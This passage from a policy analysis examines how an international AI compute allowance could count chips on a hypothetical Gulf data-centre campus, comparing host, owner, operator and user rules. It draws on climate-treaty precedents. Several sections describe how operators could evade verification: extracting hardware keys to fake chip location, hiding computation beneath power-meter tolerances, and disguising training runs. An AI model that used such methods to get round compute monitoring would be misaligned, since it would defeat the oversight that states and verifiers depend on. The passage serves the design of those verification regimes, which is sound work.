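The formula also works for a limit on use if operations performed replace capacity, but the shares may change. If the Emirati company's chips ran at 75% of their capacity and the American company's at 50%, each company's chips would perform half of the operations. An owner rule would then charge the two states equally, even though the American company owned more of the chips.

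### What a verifier tracks under a host rule

To apply a host rule, a verifier would have to:

1. List every site in the UAE that holds AI chips, including warehouses and repair shops, and agree with the government on where each site ends.
2. Count the chips at each site by type and convert the counts to H100-equivalents using an agreed table.
3. Record the serial numbers and compare them with manufacturers' sales records and other states' declarations.
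4. Follow every chip that leaves a site until it reaches another site, enters another country or becomes scrap.

The list of sites is the most likely to be incomplete. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the UAE could keep another 100,000 chips in about 20 sites of just under 10 megawatts each, which satellites might miss. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images and other public information with supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would need to find even small groups of chips, because a single 72-chip rack from the invented campus would equal 180 H100s, 11 times the limit their draft sets outside monitored facilities.

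Counting the chips is fairly easy once inspectors are inside. The electricity meter alone would not be enough, because a small error in the assumed power per chip makes a large difference to the count. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the same 200 megawatts would supply 111,000 chips, and the UAE's total would be 28,000 H100-equivalents higher. Inspectors could instead check a random sample of the campus's roughly 1,400 racks against the declared inventory. If 2% of the racks held undeclared chips, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those racks.

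Inspectors must then make sure the chips stay where they counted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to do this. The simpler one is to install security cameras, which inspectors could do immediately if the host let them in.

A second way to check where chips are is to time their replies to messages from servers in known places. The delay limits how far away a chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within about 100 km of the server. If the server is in the city of Abu Dhabi, the chip must be in the UAE or its waters, which is precise enough for a host rule. The method requires new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. It also depends on a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could send the chip abroad and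 leave another device in Abu Dhabi to reply in its place.

The host rule avoids double counting, but it leaves chips on the high seas without a host state, and a shipment from Dubai to Houston spends weeks there. The obvious solution is to keep counting the chips against the UAE until they arrive. The agreement would also need a procedure for chips destroyed in war, a real possibility in the Gulf after the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres. The UAE would want to remove those chips from its total, and inspectors would want to see the wreckage first.

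### Can the host stop a foreign company's work?

Under a limit on capacity, the UAE would only have to control the number of chips, not stop any particular job. It could do this without the American company's passwords, by refusing to admit a shipment or connect a building to the grid. If the UAE were 25,000 H100-equivalents over its allowance, it could also order the removal of 10,000 chips, or about 140 racks.

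A limit on use would be harder for the UAE to enforce. Suppose an American developer is training a model on 20,000 chips spread over several halls, and the run is about to take the UAE over its allowance. Emirati officials cannot tell which racks the run is using, because the American cloud company has the records. They can order the company to stop the run, and it has good reason to obey because it owns 60,000 chips in the UAE. If it refuses, they can still cut the network or the power, but that would disrupt every other customer.

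Officials could try reducing the power instead of cutting it off. Halving the electricity would probably reduce the computing by less than half, since chips tend to perform more operations per watt when they run more slowly. The American company would also choose which jobs to keep running, and might well keep the training run and drop something else.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so this developer could resume the run in Texas from the latest copy. The UAE would have stopped the computing that counted against its allowance without stopping the run. That would be enough to enforce a national allowance under a host rule, but not an agreement that also limits individual runs.

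The UAE could avoid some of these problems by acting before the campus opened. For example, it could require the operator to put each large customer in a separate hall, with its own power supply and network connection, and to tell the government which customer was in which hall. Officials could then shut down one customer without shutting down the others. They might still hesitate, since the UAE depends on American permission for its chips and would not want a public fight with an American cloud company.

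### Saudi Arabia's draft law on data centres under foreign law

A host rule works only if the host government can get into the building, or at least turn off the power. Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would limit its right to do either in some data centres.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published the draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The law would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the country under foreign law. Lawyers call such a site a "data embassy", and Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

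The Saudi law still appears to be a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated law firm guide, states that the law is not in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a consultancy's July summary of recent Saudi AI policies, does not list the law, which is weak evidence but consistent with the guide.

The draft describes three types of "hub". Each can be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explains.

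| Type of hub | Who runs it | What foreign law governs | What Saudi authorities could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | The hub's data and services | Enter only in emergencies, such as a fire |
| Extended | An operator whose compliance a foreign government guarantees | The hub's data and services | Unclear, because the draft only hints at similar immunities |
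| Virtual | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The customers' content | Act against hosting or processing that could harm Saudi Arabia or another state |

Private hubs are the most serious challenge to a host rule. Suppose the invented campus were in Saudi Arabia and the US government ran a fifth of it, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, as a private hub. A host rule would count the whole campus against Saudi Arabia. But Saudi officials could not enter the American section to count the chips, and the hub's immunities would extend to its "technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. They might not be able to cut the power either. O'Connell (2025), a lawyer in the region, reports in the note *KSA* that Saudi Arabia would promise each guest government to safeguard the hub's connectivity and resources.

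The Saudi Council of Ministers could end the arrangement to protect national security or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations, but this might take too long to be useful. Pinsent Masons report that the law's provisions would continue to apply for at least 120 days after termination. Mondaq's article-by-article summary, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, gives 120 days as an example for virtual hubs only; for private hubs, the agreement between the two governments would set the period. In 120 days at 50% utilisation, the American section could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the ceiling for a single training run in Scher and colleagues' draft.

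Saudi Arabia may have a way round this, because the draft also provides that nothing in it should prejudice the country's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Saudi lawyers could argue that a breach of an international agreement would damage diplomatic relations and that Saudi officials could therefore enter at once, though the American government would presumably disagree.

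Virtual hubs are much less of a problem. The foreign law would cover what customers store and process, but not the building or the chips, and a Saudi-incorporated company would run the site. Inspectors could count the machines without looking at anyone's data. A limit on use would be harder to check, because inspectors might need a foreign court's cooperation to find out what a customer had been computing.

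None of this would change which country the chips are in. An ordinary embassy is still on the host's territory, even though the host's police may not enter without permission. A host rule based on territory would therefore give a clear answer for private hubs, but it would count the chips against the allowance of a state that had given up much of its power over them.

Saudi Arabia could accept the charge and insist on rights of inspection and shutdown in each agreement with a guest government. Alternatively, the allowance agreement could charge private hubs to the guest as an exception. This has some logic, since the guest government would run the hub for its sole use. O'Connell reports that the planned Saudi regulator would keep a register of hubs and the foreign states connected with them. A verifier could use the register to see where the exception applied, but would need the guest's consent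 to count the chips. The two governments could also move chips from one allowance to the other by signing a new agreement.

The exception could also become large. Saudi Arabia's data-centre capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to about 440 in 2025 (Diaaeddine, *Saudi Arabia's data center race*, 2026). A private hub the size of the invented campus would equal almost half of the 2025 total. Other countries may also adopt the idea, which the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) promotes with a general framework for "digital embassies". A host rule without an exception would discourage countries from hosting foreign hubs, because each hub would use up part of the host's allowance.

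Saudi Arabia might have another argument for counting the compute against the guest's allowance. In May 2025, analysts and people in the industry told Computer Weekly that the law would help the country get AI chips that US export controls had kept from it. If the US government approved a shipment because American law would govern the data hall, Saudi Arabia could reasonably ask why the chips should count against its own allowance.

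### What a verifier tracks under an owner rule

The Saudi difficulty would largely disappear under an owner rule, since the location of the chips would no longer matter. The verifier would need much more paperwork, though. For each chip, it would have to:

1. Find out who holds title, from purchase contracts, invoices and delivery records that list the serial number.
2. Check whether the company that has the chip bought it or leases it, and whether the lease will eventually transfer title.
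3. Look for liens, which are lenders' claims on the chip as security for a debt, and check whether any lender has taken possession after a default.
4. Identify the shareholders of the company that holds title, and work out who controls it.
5. Follow the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent and apply an agreed test of nationality.

An owner rule would also need most of the inventory that a host rule requires, since contracts do not prove that the chips are on the campus. An inspector could not tell the Emirati company's racks from the American company's by looking at them, and would have to check serial numbers against the contracts.

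Leases would cause particular trouble in the Gulf. In a common form of Islamic finance called *ijara*, a bank buys an asset and leases it to the customer instead of lending money at interest. Suppose the Emirati company got its 40,000 chips this way from a British bank. The bank would hold title, so a strict owner rule would count 100,000 H100-equivalents against the United Kingdom, which has no other connection to the campus. The agreement could treat the customer as the owner if the lease is really a way to finance a purchase, but the verifier would then have to interpret every lease.

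Company accounts would not settle the matter, because a verifier that added them up could count the same chips twice. Under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, a company that leases equipment from another for more than a year usually records its right to use the equipment as an asset. The company that leases it out may keep the equipment itself on its books.

A lien usually leaves title with the borrower, so it would not affect a count by owner unless the lender took the chips. If the Emirati company defaulted and a Japanese lender took 20,000 of its chips, 50,000 H100-equivalents would move from the UAE's allowance to Japan's, perhaps without interrupting the work running on them. The United States and the UAE both have registers where lenders can record claims on movable property. These would help a verifier find liens, but an entry need not list every serial number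 and does not prove who owns the chips.

If American investors held 30% of the Emirati company, dividing its chips by shareholding would move 30,000 H100-equivalents to the United States, raising the American total to 180,000 and lowering the Emirati total to 70,000. These totals would change whenever someone traded the shares, and if the company were listed on a stock exchange, the verifier might never identify all the shareholders.

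Charging all the chips to the controlling shareholder's state is simpler, but it can make a state's total change suddenly. If control meant holding more than half of the shares, an Emirati investor who went from 51% to 49% could remove all 100,000 of the company's chips from the UAE's total. If no other investor had a majority, the agreement would need a second test to decide which state to charge.

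If the Emirati company bought its chips through a subsidiary registered in Ireland, a rule based on registration would count them against Ireland's allowance. Counting them against the allowance of the ultimate parent's state seems better, because a company can set up a subsidiary much more easily than it can change who controls it. But the verifier would have to trace the whole chain of ownership, and some of the companies in it might be in countries that keep ownership secret.

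An owner rule is therefore more likely than a host rule to miss chips or count them twice. If a leasing company from a state outside the agreement owned 10,000 of the chips, the parties' shares would add up to only 0.9, and 25,000 H100-equivalents would count against no party. Under a host rule, the same chips would still count against the UAE.

The owner's state may also be unable to stop the work. In the example, the United States could order the American cloud company to shut down any job on the campus, including those on the Emirati company's chips. The UAE is answerable for 100,000 H100-equivalents that the American company operates. It could order the Emirati company to intervene, but that company has no logins. The Emirati company could cut the power, but only because it also owns the building.

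### Emirati chips in the United States

Under an owner rule, chips that Emirati companies own in the United States would also count against the UAE's allowance. This could matter a great deal, because the UAE has promised to match its own AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. If the Emirati company bought all the chips for a site in Texas with the same capacity as the campus at home, that whole site would count too.

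| Site | UAE, host rule | US, host rule | UAE, owner rule | US, owner rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus in the UAE | 250,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Site in Texas | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |

If only the campus in the UAE is counted, the UAE would prefer an owner rule, which would count 100,000 H100-equivalents against its allowance instead of 250,000. If the Texas site is included, it would prefer a host rule. A state's total under the host rule minus its total under the owner rule equals the foreign-owned capacity on its territory minus the capacity its companies own abroad. The two rules would therefore give the UAE the same total if the Emirati company owned 150,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, as much as the American company owned in the UAE.

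The two rules could have different effects even if the totals were equal. Under the owner rule, 150,000 of the UAE's 250,000 chips would then be in Texas, where Emirati officials could not enter the building or cut the power without American help. The UAE could order its company to sell the chips or refuse new customers, but an American court might hold the company to its existing contracts. The United States could shut the site down, but it would have less reason to, because the chips would not count against its allowance. An agreement with an owner rule would therefore have to require host states to admit inspectors and enforce shutdowns for chips that count against another state's allowance.

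## Counting one campus by operator or by user

An operator rule would count all 250,000 H100-equivalents on the invented campus against the United States, because the American cloud company runs every machine. A user rule would count 200,000 against the United States and 50,000 against the UAE, because American customers use 80% of the computing power and Emirati customers use 20%. The evidence for both counts is mostly in the cloud company's own systems, and an inspector could not learn who can log in to the machines by counting racks.

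### Deciding which company is the operator

Several companies have some power over the machines. The Emirati company can cut the electricity because it owns the building, a contractor may replace failed chips, and a large customer may assign its own jobs to machines. An operator rule needs a test to determine which of these companies is the operator.

The test for who operates a campus could be administrator access to the management software, the scheduling of jobs, or the power to cut off a customer. In an ordinary public cloud, one company has all three. But suppose an American developer rents 40,000 of the campus's chips for a year, as whole machines. The developer schedules its own jobs and has administrator access to the machines' operating systems, but the cloud company can still lock it out. If scheduling were the test, the developer would be the operator of 100,000 H100-equivalents,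 and counting by operator would start to produce the same results as counting by user.

The power to cut off a customer is therefore the better test, and it is also what makes an operator useful to a government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) rates closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", because cloud companies control their hardware physically and through software. Cloud companies can also slow a customer down, or refuse to start a large training run until the developer shows that a government has approved it. They can't yet block a particular AI model without looking at the customer's code and data. The US government could have the developer's account closed, but it would need the developer's help to stop one model and leave the rest running.

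Contractors' staff may also hold administrator accounts, so the agreement could define the operator as the company that can remove everyone else's administrators.

To apply that definition, a verifier would need the service contracts, a list of administrator accounts with each holder's employer, and the log of who created and removed those accounts. An inspector could also run a live test by opening a trial account, asking the American company to suspend it, and then asking the Emirati company's staff to restore it. If the staff succeeded, the American company would not have sole control, even if the contract gave it sole control.

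Researchers working from public information have to use a looser definition. Richardson and colleagues started with a list of well-known companies they presumed to be operators, then checked each case by hand and left out companies that supplied only finance or hardware. The list includes Equinix, which mostly leases space to companies that bring their own machines. Their estimate that American companies operate 48% of foreign data-centre investment may therefore include sites where the American company could not shut out a cloud customer.

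### Subsidiaries and shared operation

The ultimate parent is usually a better test of the operator's nationality than the place of registration, as it is under an owner rule. By that test, if the American company ran the campus through a subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi, all 250,000 H100-equivalents would still count against the United States' allowance.

The parent test could fail if Emirati staff held all the administrator accounts and Emirati law forbade the subsidiary to cut off customers on a foreign government's orders. The United States would then answer for machines that the American parent could not control. A verifier could check whether the parent could still replace the subsidiary's directors and administrators. If the American company only licensed its software to an independent Emirati firm, that firm would be the operator.

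Two companies might also run the campus together. If an Emirati partner ran one hall with 30,000 chips and the American company ran the rest, the verifier could count 75,000 H100-equivalents against the UAE and 175,000 against the United States. If both companies ran the same machines, there would be no natural way to divide them, so the agreement could split the capacity equally, at 125,000 each, or make the companies name a lead operator with the power to remove the other's administrators.

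How the partners share control also matters. If both had to approve every customer, either government could keep a customer out by ordering its own company to refuse. If either partner could admit customers alone, neither government could keep one out by itself. An equal split would count half the campus against each state's allowance in both cases, although the states would have much less control in the second.

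Under the operator rule, each state's total would change rarely but by large amounts. If the American company's contract ended and the Emirati company took over, all 250,000 H100-equivalents would move to the UAE's allowance, even if the chips, owners and customers stayed the same. The agreement would need a notice period, and the verifier would have to confirm that the American company's accounts no longer worked.

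### Following the chain of users

The developer with 40,000 chips may not use them all itself. Suppose it sublets 8,000 to a French start-up, which trains its own model on them. It uses another 10,000 to run a finished model, whose customers include an Emirati ministry and a Brazilian bank. Counting could stop at any of three points:

1. **The first tenant.** The verifier needs only the operator's contracts. All 40,000 chips count against the United States, including those the French company uses.
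2. **The last company that can run its own software on the chips.** The start-up's 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, count against France. The campus's totals become 180,000 for the United States, 50,000 for the UAE and 20,000 for France.
3. **The model's customers.** If the ministry sent a quarter of the questions, a quarter of the 10,000 chips would count against the UAE, or 6,250 H100-equivalents.

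The third option is impractical. The software that runs AI models processes questions from many people together, so one chip may be serving users in several countries at once. The developer would also have to tell the verifier where its customers were and how much computing each answer took.

The second seems the best place to stop, because the start-up, not the ministry, decides what the chips compute. Heim and colleagues draw a similar line in their proposals, which cover services that let customers use hardware flexibly but not those that offer only ready-made models. Some cases would still be awkward, such as a bank that uses an online service to adapt the developer's model to its own data. The bank chooses the data but not the software, so the developer would remain the user.

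American lawmakers have had trouble with the same boundary in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. An allowance agreement with a similarly narrow definition would leave some rented computing unassigned to any user.

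If 5% of the campus were between tenants, 12,500 H100-equivalents would count against no one under a capacity limit, unless the agreement assigned them to the operator's state by default.

Tenants can also change quickly. Heim and colleagues report that cloud companies rent some machines by the second and others for months. A quarterly average would be steadier than a count on a single day. If an Emirati university took over 20,000 chips from American customers for the last nine days of a 90-day quarter, a count on the final day would move 50,000 H100-equivalents to the UAE, while the average would move 5,000.

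### Checking who the customers are

A user rule depends on knowing each customer's nationality. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power on a large scale to establish who their customers are, as banks already must. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the computing threshold as technology changed.

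In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed something similar, which AGORA lists as not finalised. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report large AI training, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal covered only foreign customers, so the American cloud company would not have had to check the companies that use 80% of the invented campus. A user rule would need checks on them too, because the verifier has to know that they are American.

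Until recently, American export law gave cloud companies little reason to trace their tenants' ownership. For nearly twenty years they had understood that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the Remote Access Security Act was still going through Congress in late July. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 instead covers large Chinese tenants through conditions on chip exports.

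That rule's threshold, about 760 H100-equivalents, would equal roughly 300 of the campus's chips. If a treaty used the same threshold, the cloud company would have at most about 330 customers to check. With so few, it could investigate each one as thoroughly as banks investigate risky clients, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns the customer. It would need to do so because, as Heim and colleagues warn, customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies routinely collect, such as billing addresses and device locations.

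Smaller customers would still use some of the allowance. If they rented 10% of the campus, the agreement would need a rule for 25,000 H100-equivalents whose users nobody had investigated. It could accept the countries the customers declared, or it could count the whole amount against the operator's state. The second rule would give that state's government a reason to demand better records.

### Metering the computation

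Under a capacity limit, a verifier would only need to know who had rented which chips and for how long. A limit on use would also require it to know how many operations each customer performed.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the campus ran at 40% of that speed all year, its output would be:

*250,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

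If the American customers pooled their share for a 30-day training run, they would perform:

*200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

That is 200 times the ceiling for one run in Scher and colleagues' draft. The agreement would have to specify the number format, because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could double its count by switching to 8-bit without renting another chip. Multiplying each operation by its number of bits, as the TPP measure does, would remove this difference.

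Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computation a customer uses. The simpler one uses billing records, multiplying the chips' top speed by the hours rented and an assumed utilisation rate. The other uses measurements from the hardware, such as counts of the operations each chip performs.

The choice between billing records and hardware measurements could change the UAE's total considerably. Suppose Emirati customers ran their chips at 20% of full speed and American customers ran theirs at 45%, which averages 40% for the campus. Using billing records and assuming 40% for everyone would attribute about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year to the UAE, twice as much as using hardware measurements. Billing records are harder for a customer to falsify, but they measure what the customer could have computed rather than what it did.

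Both methods rely on the operator's records. A verifier that did not trust the operator could fit its own electricity meter, but the energy that an operation takes varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide as a result. The energy readings allow at most:

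*hidden share of capacity = h × (a − b) ÷ c + s*

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the operator declares it is using. Each declared operation uses between *b* and *a* units of energy, and each hidden operation uses at least *c*. The term *s* allows for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.05, an operator that declared 40% use could secretly use another 30% of the machine's capacity. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is the smaller of the energy-based limit and the share of time left free.

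With values measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the limit was 116% of declared capacity in the worst case, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. A power meter alone is therefore much too imprecise to divide an allowance between two states. The strongest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions, cut the limit to 5.9%. If that figure held for the invented campus, the operator could still hide nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, more than two of the 30-day runs above.

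In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect energy monitoring to give coarse estimates that may reveal only large violations. They think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

Logs would allow a different approach, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting". The operator declares what every chip did, the verifier re-runs a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The invented campus has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million of them, or 39%, and leave an obvious gap in the accounts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.4%, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6% of the campus's chip-hours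 to rule it out.

### Telling training from serving

If an allowance covered only training, the UAE could host any amount of serving (also called inference), which means running a model for customers. The verifier would then have to make sure that none of it was really training. If the allowance covered all AI computing, the verifier would not need to tell the two apart.

The easiest evidence to collect comes from sensors already in the chips, which measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings taken once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. The software identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but was much less accurate on the hardest disguised cases. This method suits a cloud company checking its tenants, because a tenant normally can't alter the readings. An operator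 could alter them, so a foreign verifier would need hardware that prevented tampering.

A verifier could attach its own probe to the chips' power cables instead of relying on the chips themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current while a chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their software. A version of the software prepared for disguises detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the four methods they tried.

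A verifier can also use a probe to record only the permitted work and raise an alarm when the current looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single H200 chip. The method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together. The check can also fail without warning if the operator runs training while the verifier is recording the permitted work.

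A single meter on the building's supply would be far easier to install. Training on many chips typically alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Over a day, they detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, which nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model. But they used simulated data, and other work with a regular rhythm can cause false alarms.

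Under a user rule, there is also the problem that the building's meter might show that somebody on the campus was training a model, but not whether the customer was American or Emirati. The verifier would therefore need a meter on each large customer's power supply, which is another reason to keep those customers in separate halls.

The distinction between training and serving may also become less useful. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, developers increasingly improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, and monitors may find the two kinds of work harder to tell apart. An allowance for all computing would avoid the problem, though states that want to limit only the development of new models might resist it.

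### The cost in confidentiality

None of the sensors reads a customer's code or data, but they could still reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of power metering, cite work in which observers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A probe that the UAE or China controlled might therefore expose some of an American developer's secrets.

The logs are also sensitive, because they would show how many chips a developer had rented, when it started a large run and roughly how big its next model might be. A company could learn a lot about a competitor from them, and a government could learn when a foreign ministry or army was using AI heavily. Data-protection law would not help much, because it protects individuals more than companies.

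The operator could reveal less by sending the verifier only one total for each state. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the underlying records on the campus, without taking copies. Customers may eventually be able to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can prove which software is running inside it. Heim and colleagues caution, however, that nobody has fully tested this use in commercial data centres.

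Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that operators could get round most technical checks until researchers solve several open problems. They suggest that states could introduce whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner. At the invented campus, an inspector could probably learn more about who was using the chips from an engineer who manages customer accounts than from any sensor now available.

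### How the two rules do on the four tests

Without extra provisions, both rules would miss chips still in their crates and chips whose operator or user is from a state outside the agreement.

Accidental double counting is less likely under the operator rule, where it arises mainly when companies share control, than under the user rule, where the developer and the French start-up might both report the same 8,000 chips. The verifier could prevent this by taking the campus's total from the operator's records and using subleases only to reassign chips from one state's count to another's.

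The operator is also easier to identify than the users. An inspector can confirm who it is by watching the American company suspend an account, and the answer will probably stay the same for years. Counting by user requires constantly updated records, which on this campus come from an American company with mostly American customers. If that company listed an American customer as Emirati, the US total would fall and the UAE's would rise by the same amount, giving the UAE a reason to object. But if the company listed the customer as coming from a state outside the agreement, no party's total would rise, and the UAE would have less reason to object.

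The operator rule counts the campus against the allowance of the United States, which can have any customer's account closed. But the United States would then be using part of its allowance on the 50,000 H100-equivalents that Emirati customers rent. It might press the operator to turn them away, and the UAE might not accept an agreement that gave Washington control over its ministries' computing. As under an owner rule, the agreement would also have to require the host to admit inspectors.

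The user rule counts computation against the home state of the user that decides to run it. If the American developer stopped a run in Abu Dhabi and resumed it in Texas, the computation would still count against the United States.

| Rule | H100-equivalents charged | What the verifier tracks | How often the count changes | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | UAE 250,000 | Sites, chips and shipments | When chips arrive, leave or break | The host may be unable to stop one customer's work |
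| Owner | US 150,000; UAE 100,000 | Title, leases, lenders' claims and ultimate parents | When chips or companies change hands | The owner may have no control over the chips |
| Operator | US 250,000 | Administrator accounts, service contracts and the power to cut off customers | When the operating contract changes, perhaps every few years | Companies can share control or hold it only on paper |
| User | US 200,000; UAE 50,000 | Tenants, subtenants, their nationality and their chip-hours or FLOP | Whenever a tenant changes, possibly within seconds | The verifier depends on the operator's confidential records |

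## How older agreements counted assets that cross borders

Governments have already had to decide which state's total should include ship emissions, tanks, fish and uranium. They tried or considered a version of each of the four rules, and most of the agreements lasted long enough for states and companies to find the weak points.

### Emissions and electricity

Each party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, reports an inventory of its greenhouse-gas emissions. The inventories mostly follow a host rule, under which emissions count against the state where they occur. Governments can calculate much of the total from fuel statistics, since burning a tonne of a given fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide. Experts nominated by the parties then review the reports.

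Trade in electricity creates a problem for this rule, much as rented computing power would. In the early 1990s Denmark got about 97% of its electricity from thermal power stations, many of them burning coal, while Norway got over 99% from hydropower. In a dry year Norway imported electricity, which could raise Denmark's emissions. UNFCCC (1996), a note by the treaty's secretariat, offers two ways to count these emissions. The exporting state could count them, or it could subtract them from its total and the importing state could add them to its own.

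Counting the emissions against the importer would hold the user of the electricity responsible, but the importer would depend on the exporter for the data. The two states would also have to agree on which power stations had supplied the electricity, how to divide transmission losses and what to do when three or more countries traded. Using the exporter's average emissions per unit of electricity could misstate the emissions from a sale. If nuclear plants run all the time and a coal plant starts up only to serve the foreign customer, the average is too low. The two countries' combined total would still be right, provided both used the same figure for the sale.

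In December 1996 the parties to the UN climate convention stressed that states should report their emissions inventories without adjustments and give any adjustments separately (UNFCCC 1996). A host rule for compute would treat Stargate UAE like a Danish power station, counting it in the total of the country where it is located, so demand from American users would raise the UAE's total.

### Fuel for international ships and aircraft

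A host rule does not work at sea, where much of the fuel for international transport ("bunker fuel" in the treaties) burns outside any state's territory. In 1990, aviation and shipping each produced about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions by burning this fuel.

A ship can have as many national connections as a Gulf data centre. A company in one country may own the ship, a second country may register it and a management company in a third may operate it. Charterers and sub-charterers in other countries may pay for the voyage. The secretariat's note lists eight options for counting the emissions and the objections to each.

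| Option | Whose total would include the emissions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No state's; governments report them separately | Leaves open who must reduce them |
| 2 | Every state's, in proportion to its other emissions | Ignores how much shipping or flying a state does |
| 3 | The state where the fuel was sold | Ships and aircraft can buy fuel elsewhere |
| 4 | The home state of the transport company or operator, or the state of registration | Companies can merge, move or change leases; registry states may have little to do with operations |
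| 5 | The state of departure or arrival, or both | Hard to calculate for trips with many short stops |
| 6 | The state where the passengers or cargo start or finish, or both | No system for collecting the data |
| 7 | The home state of the passengers or the cargo's owner | Cargo can change owners on the way |
| 8 | The state whose air or waters the trip crosses | Misses emissions over international waters |

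Charging the state whose waters the ship crosses would be a host rule. Charging the shipping company's home state would be an owner or operator rule, and charging the cargo owner's home state would be close to a user rule.

The choice would have moved large amounts of emissions between countries. The marine section of the UNFCCC (1996) note gives each country's share of the world cargo fleet by ownership in 1992 and its share of marine fuel oil supplied in 1993.

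| State | Share of fleet owned, by tonnage | Share of marine fuel oil supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| United States | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| Singapore | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Netherlands | Not among the 19 largest owners | 12.3% |

Greece would have preferred to count emissions against the state where the fuel was sold, and the Netherlands would have preferred to count them against the shipowner's state. Shares of tonnage are only a rough guide to emissions, because ships of the same tonnage burn different amounts of fuel.

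The secretariat thought that only one of the three versions of option 4, assigning emissions to the shipping company's state, might give that state a useful way to reduce them. The ship's operator was too far removed from the data and the main financial decisions. In a data centre the reverse is nearly true, because the cloud company that operates the chips has the customer records and can close an account. The word "operator" therefore does not transfer well from shipping to computing.

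In December 1996 the parties discarded options 2, 7 and 8 and kept the other five for further work. They did not choose one, partly because the data were poor. UN statistics put world sales of marine fuel at nearly 100 million tonnes in 1990 but left out some countries, including China and Russia. Sources that covered every country suggested 150 million tonnes.

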